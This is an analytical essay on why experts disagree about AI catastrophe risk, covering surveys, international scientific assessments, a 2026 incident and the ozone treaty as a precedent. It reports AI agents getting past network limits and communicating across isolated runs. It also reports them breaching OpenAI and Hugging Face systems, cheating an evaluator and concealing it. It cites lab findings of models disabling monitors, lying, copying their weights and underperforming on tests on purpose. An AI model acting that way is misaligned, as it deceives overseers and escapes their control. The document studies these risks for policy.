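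To find out why such groups disagree, the institute then recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

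Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours, and their median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this change had little to do with the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

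| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group after discussion, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group after discussion, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
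| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |

Different definitions cannot explain all of the variation in the table. The LEAP figures are not the highest, although they should be if all respondents agreed, because killing a tenth of humanity is a lower threshold than killing everyone.

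### Why the experts disagree

One possible explanation is that the sceptics don't know the arguments. Severin Field tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and getting 111 responses. Participants rated how well they knew several concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system would pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal. It is central to the case for worrying about loss of control, yet 63% of the respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is a mistake.)

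Respondents who knew the concept were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had participants read a short passage and found no clear change in their views. Some of the passages warned about advanced AI, and one was an ordinary news story.

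The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against ignorance as the main cause. Its sceptics had weeks to study the concerned group's arguments and could summarise them well, but still didn't accept them. The two groups also didn't differ much about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

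They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to more basic assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often been fatal for less intelligent species, such as large mammals.

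Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If other cruxes have similarly small effects, governments that wait for experts to agree will probably not have an answer by 2030.

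However, the two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a very large fall in population or widespread misery was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. Some of the sceptics also considered their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". A minister who cited the sceptics as a reason to do nothing would misrepresent at least some of them.

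### The best-known researchers

Hinton mainly argues that people have no experience of controlling anything more intelligent than themselves, and that there are very few examples in nature of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of the danger as 10–20%, whereas *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives about 50%. The figures differ because, as Hinton said in 2024, his own estimate was above 50% but he quoted 10–20% to take account of colleagues who were less worried.

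Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, worries about machines that follow instructions too literally: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". If designers give a powerful system a goal that leaves out something people value, the system may sacrifice it to reach the goal. The system also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 54% of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, although most did not think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

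*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Bengio's estimate as 20%. He puts more weight on the lack of any known method for making a superhuman system safe. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. In October 2025, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, which means that disagreement among experts would keep the ban in place.

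*The Economics of p(doom)* lists LeCun's estimate as 0%. He argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. This argument is about timing, and it would be weaker if language models kept improving. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that takes a different approach. He also directly disagrees with Russell about control, arguing that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that engineers will be able to build in safe objectives.

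Ng doesn't see how AI could wipe out humanity. In 2023 he also argued that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. That might be true, but it can't explain the views of academics who have nothing to gain from such rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected in 2024 to using extinction probabilities in policy, set out a fuller position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The three place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence would result. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in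 people and organisations than on capability, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, not a policy of leaving AI alone, and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in wording can greatly change estimates. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), the institute published a test in 2023 in which people were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5%. When asked for a "1-in-X" chance, with examples such as being struck by lightning, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. AI researchers may be steadier with probabilities than most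 people, but wording affects their answers too. In the AI Impacts survey, they gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 as the equivalent year for every occupation, although the two questions ask nearly the same thing.

Some LEAP results are also harder to interpret because panellists were predicting what the panel itself would think, which may differ from a forecast about AI itself. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error that the institute made when it first reported one such question and then corrected. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed.

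People also choose whether to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the AI Impacts questions and said that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, had declined to answer them. Grace replied to such criticism in a 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so that figure was not produced by worried enthusiasts.

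That leaves the people who, like Dietterich, stayed away because they disagreed with the premise. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might be about 10% of non-respondents, and expects their absence to have a small effect. But only 15 of every 100 researchers invited took part, so 10% of the non-respondents would be 8.5 people for every 15 respondents. If they would all have answered zero, including them would lower the median to the answer now about a fifth of the way up from the lowest. That answer is below 5%, because 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. This is a worst case based on a very weak poll, but the 5% median is less secure than Grace suggests. The London survey is more exposed to the same problem because its response rate was 4%.

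It is also unclear whose opinion a government should want. People who publish at AI conferences know how the systems work, but most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with the main ideas about how those systems might escape control. His sample included fewer than a dozen safety researchers, who knew those ideas well but knew less about some standard machine-learning methods. Answers also differ across the profession. In a 2022 survey of researchers from computational linguistics conferences, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

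Superforecasters have the best general record of prediction, but mostly on questions settled within a few years. They may still be better than specialists at forecasting AI in the short term. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups expected that at the end of 2026 the longest task AI could complete this reliably would take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured a model at just over three hours. If both groups underestimate progress, LEAP's figures for the rapid scenario deserve more attention than those for the slow one.

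A more basic limit of all these surveys is that AI researchers who give a 5% chance of extinction can offer only a judgement, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. Climate scientists, by contrast, base their agreement that human activity is warming the planet on measurements. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. So even if every AI researcher said 5%, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the scientific consensus on climate change. But the surveys do refute the claim that only a fringe of the field is worried, which is the main use Grace claims for them.

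### Two camps or a spread of opinion

Field concluded that AI experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is that certain beliefs go together. For example, experts who think future AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think people can always switch it off. But the same pattern would appear if experts' views ranged continuously from relaxed to worried, with most somewhere in the middle.

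His own figures fit the line better. Participants rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.19. It would have been 2 if half had chosen 1 and half 5, and about 1.4 if participants had divided equally among the five answers. Two hostile camps could not have produced a spread of 1.19, though two mildly opposed groups could have. 77% of the participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought that people overstate them.

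The larger surveys also don't show experts split into two distinct camps. In the AI Impacts survey, 64% of participants gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in its forecasts came from experts disagreeing with one another. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. The adversarial collaboration had two distinct camps only because the organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly.

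Television debates and parliamentary hearings that pair someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of catastrophe, with someone like Yann LeCun, who dismisses the risk, may give officials the impression that scientists are evenly split over whether AI is dangerous. Most of the field falls between the two and thinks catastrophe is unlikely but worth worrying about. An official who claims an even split is therefore wrong about what scientists believe, whether or not the mistake is sincere.

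Opinion about extinction has changed little. The median probability that AI Impacts' respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer. Views on priorities changed more, with the share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rising from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. In LEAP's surveys, experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 slightly raised their average forecast of AI's overall impact in 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

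Governments paid little attention to extinction from AI in 2016 and held an international summit on AI safety in 2023, yet the typical researcher's estimate of the risk was the same in both years. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis that disagreement blocks action. If experts' opinions influenced the change in government attention, it was probably because prominent researchers began to state theirs in public, since the field as a whole had not become more alarmed.

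## How scientific assessments of AI word the disagreement

Ministers are more likely to learn what AI researchers believe from a scientific assessment, in which experts review the evidence for governments, than from a survey. An assessment's exact wording matters because officials can quote it. Ministers will look for a sentence that supports what they want to do, whether it treats the danger as established or says that experts disagree. Two groups now write such assessments for AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

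### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for an assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks. An interim version came out in May 2024. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, was the work of 96 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition that February.

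More than 30 people wrote the second edition, which recommends no policies. Bengio was the chair, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments. The writers alone decided which comments to accept. Governments could therefore comment on the text but not veto it, whereas member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve its summaries line by line.

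This arrangement makes the text better evidence of what scientists think, because diplomats could not weaken or add sentences. But it also means that no government has accepted the findings. The writers state in a disclaimer that they do not necessarily speak for the governments that supported the work. In securitization theory's terms, scientists have made a claim that their audience, the governments, has neither accepted nor rejected.

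Researchers who doubt the extreme scenarios took part in both editions. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, was also a senior adviser. In the January 2025 edition, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

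The United States took part in the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but did not back the second. In January 2025 Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel, to which 30 countries had nominated members. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29, the same countries without the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general. Doubt about the science would be an odd reason to stay out, because the report already recorded that doubt and taking part did not commit a government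 to its contents.

### How the wording changed

Each version has a passage on loss of control, the route to catastrophe that AI researchers dispute most. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". It added that expert opinion could offer some guidance where research was scarce, but could not replace research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quoted the January 2025 version's passage to show that experts had not agreed. The table compares the three versions.

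| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "Highly contentious" | Opinion "varies greatly" about the next several years | Opinion "varies greatly", with no period given |
| Positions described | "A subset of researchers" thinks the risk deserves consideration; others see little progress towards dangerous systems | Implausible; modest likelihood but worth attention; likely | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention |
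| Current systems | Experts debate whether capable enough agents will exist in the medium term | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | "Early signs" of the capabilities, but below the necessary level |

Both passages use the words "varies greatly," although the evidence grew considerably in the year between them. But the question changed slightly, because the January passage was about the next several years and the February one has no time limit. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI in 2060 could have called the risk implausible under the January wording but not under the February one.

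The February key findings also describe two positions where the January version described three. They no longer list separately the experts who think loss of control is likely, which makes the passage sound calmer. But the non-sceptical position is very broad, since it includes anyone whose estimate is high enough to justify some attention. An expert who says 2% and one who says 90% could both hold it. Surveys show a spread of opinion with many experts in the middle, which the January wording described better. A hurried reader of the February version could imagine two equal camps. Neither version indicates how many experts hold each view.

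The second edition was more informative in other ways. Bengio and colleagues traced the disagreement to three questions about future AI systems: what they will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. People would lose control only if the systems' capabilities, behavior, and deployment all allowed it.

The relevant capabilities include making long plans, deceiving people and evading monitoring. A system must also have a propensity to use them against its developers' wishes. This might happen because somebody instructs it to, or because training gave it the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The system also needs an environment where it can do harm. For example, a system with access to cloud computing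 might be able to copy itself, but a customer service chatbot could not.

Scientists cannot settle the question about deployment by themselves, because companies and governments decide what access AI systems get. Two experts who agree about the technology may disagree about the danger because one has more faith in regulators. Their disagreement is then partly about what governments will do, so a government that waits for them to agree is waiting for an answer that depends partly on its own decisions.

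The February edition had a good deal of laboratory evidence about capabilities to draw on. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. Some models scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In an interview with Transformer about the new edition, Yoshua Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

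But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The best agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The writers concluded that loss of control was beyond current systems. That conclusion depended on a measurement that changes quickly, and METR has since found a model that can reliably finish programming tasks that would take a person just over three hours.

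The January 2025 edition went out of date even faster. Work on the text ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He advised people to read the risk assessments with this in mind. An annual assessment of AI can accurately record what experts agreed on and still be out of date when a minister reads it.

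### The evidence dilemma

Both editions describe the problem this creates for governments. In the second, Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Loss of control is an especially hard case because, according to the assessment, it is difficult to say at what level of capability a model would be dangerous enough to justify compulsory precautions. Several abilities might also combine in ways that researchers don't yet understand, so a developer could cross that threshold without noticing. More testing would help only if the tests were reliable, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

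The dilemma is a reason to doubt that governments should wait for experts to agree, but it doesn't settle how early they should act. To decide that, they would need to compare the harm from a useless precaution with the harm from a late one. A rule requiring companies to report accidents is easy to repeal if it proves pointless, while a worldwide ban on larger models would do far more harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary. The writers came close to giving advice when they said that managing loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation" despite the uncertainty, but they left the choice of preparations to governments.

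The Singapore document responds to the disagreement by calling for better methods of assessing the risk, which would produce more evidence and consensus. That is sensible advice for scientists, but the adversarial collaboration gives governments little reason to expect consensus soon.

### The UN Panel

The second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is newer and answers to a wider group of governments. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Panel (2026) published its first report in July 2026. Its mandate is to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements" and to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The mandate covers only non-military AI, so the Panel cannot assess military uses, over which the great powers compete most directly.

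Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. UN staff support the members but do not direct their scientific work, and their findings do not need UN approval. The members describe the July report as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

The UN Panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is not entirely independent confirmation, because at least four Panel members besides Bengio had contributed to the report's January 2025 edition: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. But they are a small part of the 40-member Panel, which includes people from China, Russia and the United States.

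In July, the Panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An AI agent is a system that can plan and act by itself to reach a goal. The Panel added that evidence was growing of agents already violating instructions, and that in laboratories AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. It also warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

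Despite the mandate to record disagreement, the executive summary contains nothing about how many experts doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. The only sign of the dispute is the word "may". An official who read only the summary would not learn that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The February key findings give almost the opposite impression.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also described the evidence dilemma less evenly than Bengio and colleagues had. The Panel said that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to use it, while Bengio and colleagues had also mentioned the danger of acting too early. The central warning on the UN's page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Both changes point towards earlier action, although the Panel recommends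 no particular policy.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about an incident involving OpenAI's agents. According to the UN's page for the brief, the incident took place between May and July, while OpenAI was training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got past restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps.

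According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no evidence of changes to its public models. Saxe, an outside expert, told the magazine that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's arrangements. He also expected people to look back on the incident as an "inflection point" because a failed test had spilled into real systems.

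Bengio made a stronger claim in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). He said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He and his colleagues had set out the same three conditions in February. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were in fact in training and testing at the time, but the systems they broke into belonged to real companies.

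The Panel did not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would remain controllable. People stopped the agents this time, but in the Panel's view that does not show they could stop more capable ones.

This differs from the February finding that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities partly because the agents of summer 2026 were newer than the models studied for that finding. They did outside the laboratory some of what earlier models had done only inside it. The two documents also make different claims about capability. The February finding was that AI systems were not capable enough for people to lose control of them irretrievably. Bengio's September statement was that the agents were capable enough to pursue a misaligned goal in the environment they were in. Both can be true, because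 an agent can be able to break into a company's systems and still be unable to survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

The remaining difference is one of definition. Four official or scientific texts define loss of control in these ways, the first two of which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets side by side:

- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the danger that people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off.
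- In the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.
- In the February 2026 edition, regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.
- In the UN brief, humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

The summer's events did not meet either definition of loss of control in the International AI Safety Report, because people regained control. Whether they met the UN definition is arguable, since OpenAI's staff and others stopped the agents, but OpenAI had clearly failed to constrain them reliably. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about whether it was loss of control, depending on which definition they used.

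The press release also suggested that AI safety may no longer be only a question of how companies govern themselves, but also "a matter of collective security". At the UN, collective security is the principle that states should treat a threat to one as a threat to all. The Panel's reason was that a local failure could spread across borders. This is a cautious move towards macrosecuritization by government-appointed scientists, and it doesn't rely on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

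### What the scientists hedge and what they state firmly

Both groups are cautious about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. In a passage that its critics quote, the Panel's brief says that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as "highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. Neither group gives its findings on loss of control a confidence rating like those the IPCC uses. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report uses scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but its key findings on loss of control contain no probability.

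Their statements about existing systems and safeguards are much firmer. AI agents have deceived evaluators and disobeyed instructions. Models can often detect when they are being tested. Nobody has a reliable method for keeping a highly autonomous system under control. Scientists who disagree about the future can accept these findings, which cover what researchers have observed and which methods they have. Andrew Ng, for example, could agree that no reliable method of control exists and still see no way for AI to kill everyone.

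The statement about "no scientific guarantees" has the same weakness. A missing guarantee would not be alarming by itself, and it does not show how bad a failure would be. Nobody can guarantee that an aeroplane won't crash, but passengers fly because engineers know roughly how often planes fail and why. The more worrying finding is that researchers lack comparable knowledge about AI agents, since tests are unreliable and methods for estimating the risk are immature.

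One of the firm statements, the press release's conclusion that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", goes too far. The release's "immediate lesson" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and a company's neglect of ordinary precautions in one incident is weak evidence that those precautions no longer work. The Panel has better support for its narrower concern that safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

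An official can therefore accurately quote either assessment to show that experts disagree about extinction. But that disagreement is no reason to reject incident reporting or independent testing of agents, because the argument for them is based on behaviour researchers have already seen.

### Objections to the UN Panel

The Panel's critics object mainly to how it explains the facts. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the September brief treated a company's misconduct as a technical mystery. They said OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforce norms weakly. They wanted the Panel to ask who had built and deployed the agents, and what incentives those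 people had to skip careful security work. They also thought that choosing an incident with agents for the first brief presumed that agents were a new kind of danger.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to the Panel's language. The Panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply humanlike minds. But it then compared the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people, and said that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues replied that the agents' written reasoning shows only which words are plausible given the training data and the context. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, made a similar complaint about a podcaster who described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations".

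This is a fair warning against reading motives into the agents' notes. It has less force against the finding about concealment, because an agent that hides its cheating is a problem for its supervisors whether or not it has anything like a motive. The dispute is largely about emphasis, since the Panel had also given some weight to the company's part. It put the neglected cybersecurity first among the lessons, and one of its members, Qinghua Lu, called for safeguards that cover "both the AI itself and the system around it".

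The practical disagreement is about remedies. Tucker and colleagues argued that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already enough reason to act, and that relying on it would avoid a "scientifically contested catastrophic-risk narrative". The Panel accepted that liability is an established way to make companies pay for unsafe activity, but noted that courts would struggle to decide what had caused a harm and what counted as reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover. Liability seems well suited to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it is a poor defence against a catastrophe, since no company could pay the damages and a court can award them only afterwards.

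A government that followed this advice, or the advice in Lazar and colleagues' reply to the 2023 Statement, might be quite strict with AI companies without calling AI a threat to humanity.

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) made a related objection to the July report. In 2019 the OECD defined AI as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who design them or set their objectives. Salvaggio expects policies based on this definition to overlook human responsibility too, and attributes the definition partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk. Salvaggio also argues that warnings about extinction are free advertising for companies that want their products to seem powerful.

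The comparison of definitions is accurate but only weakly supports the claim about Bengio. The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its own definition in 2023, before the Panel existed. Salvaggio also quotes a sentence from the July report that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so the Panel did not overlook the designers. Still, Bengio's several roles could confuse an official. He recommends no policy as chair, but as a researcher he has called for a ban on superintelligence and told Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. He keeps the roles separate in interviews, but people who quote him may not say which role he was speaking in.

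Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The Panel's stated safeguards, under which members serve in a personal capacity and UN staff don't direct their work, protect it from interference by the UN but don't remove a concern about donors. Such ties could bias the Panel towards excusing the companies' mistakes or exaggerating how powerful their products are. The September brief was critical of OpenAI, but a government that would rather ignore the brief can now question the scientists' independence, even if experts agree.

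## The ozone treaty and the science available when it was signed

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of profitable industrial chemicals. At the time, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs had damaged the ozone layer, although people often cite the treaty to show that governments will deal with a worldwide danger once scientists agree about it.

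Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's UV-B radiation, which can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. CFCs had seemed harmless for decades because they did not burn or poison people. They were also cheap, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics.

### The theory and the first bans

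In 1973 two scientists at the University of Michigan, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, were studying rocket exhaust when they worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could go on destroying ozone for decades. They believed there was very little chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified a large source of it. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in a cycle:

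Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had observed CFCs depleting ozone in the stratosphere, and industry attacked the idea. Aerosol companies sponsored an American speaking tour by Richard Scorer, a British atmospheric scientist who dismissed it. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, which put the burden of proof on the company's critics.

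Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because a pump or another propellant would usually do. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* reports that Oregon banned CFC aerosols and the large manufacturer Johnson Wax abandoned them soon after the theory became public. A federal ban followed in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. In a 2001 address to physicists, Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, recalled that millions of consumers stopped buying CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, and that the American market collapsed before the government regulated it. Governments were evidently willing to act on an unproven theory when doing so caused little disruption.

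The National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed near their current level.

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists remeasured how fast the relevant reactions happen. A minister could have concluded from the 1984 report that the danger was going away. By then world CFC production, which had dropped after the aerosol bans, was back above its old peak.

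In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health, without having to prove that the substance had done any damage. Bengio, in his dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, wants roughly the same burden of proof for AI.

### The ozone hole and the assessment

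In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set out principles for protecting the ozone layer but, as Kuthunur notes on History.com, contained no binding targets. That May, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too far-fetched. American and Japanese satellites had also recorded the loss, but their software treated the readings as errors because they were so far below the models' predictions.

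The ozone hole was a surprise because the damage was not gradual. Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that chlorine above Antarctica had risen from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone. Past that point, spring ozone collapsed. This was a case of threshold uncertainty, because scientists had expected more chlorine to do more harm but did not know there was a threshold until chlorine levels had passed it.

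Farman's team suspected chlorine. Other scientists proposed that changing winds were bringing in air with less ozone, or that the sun's activity had altered the chemistry. Benedick testified that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might not be man-made, and he dates the proof that CFCs caused it to March 1988. He had wanted strong controls, so he had no obvious reason to understate the evidence for them. *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a National Security Archive collection of declassified papers, dates the finding about three years too early by attributing it to the 1985 article.

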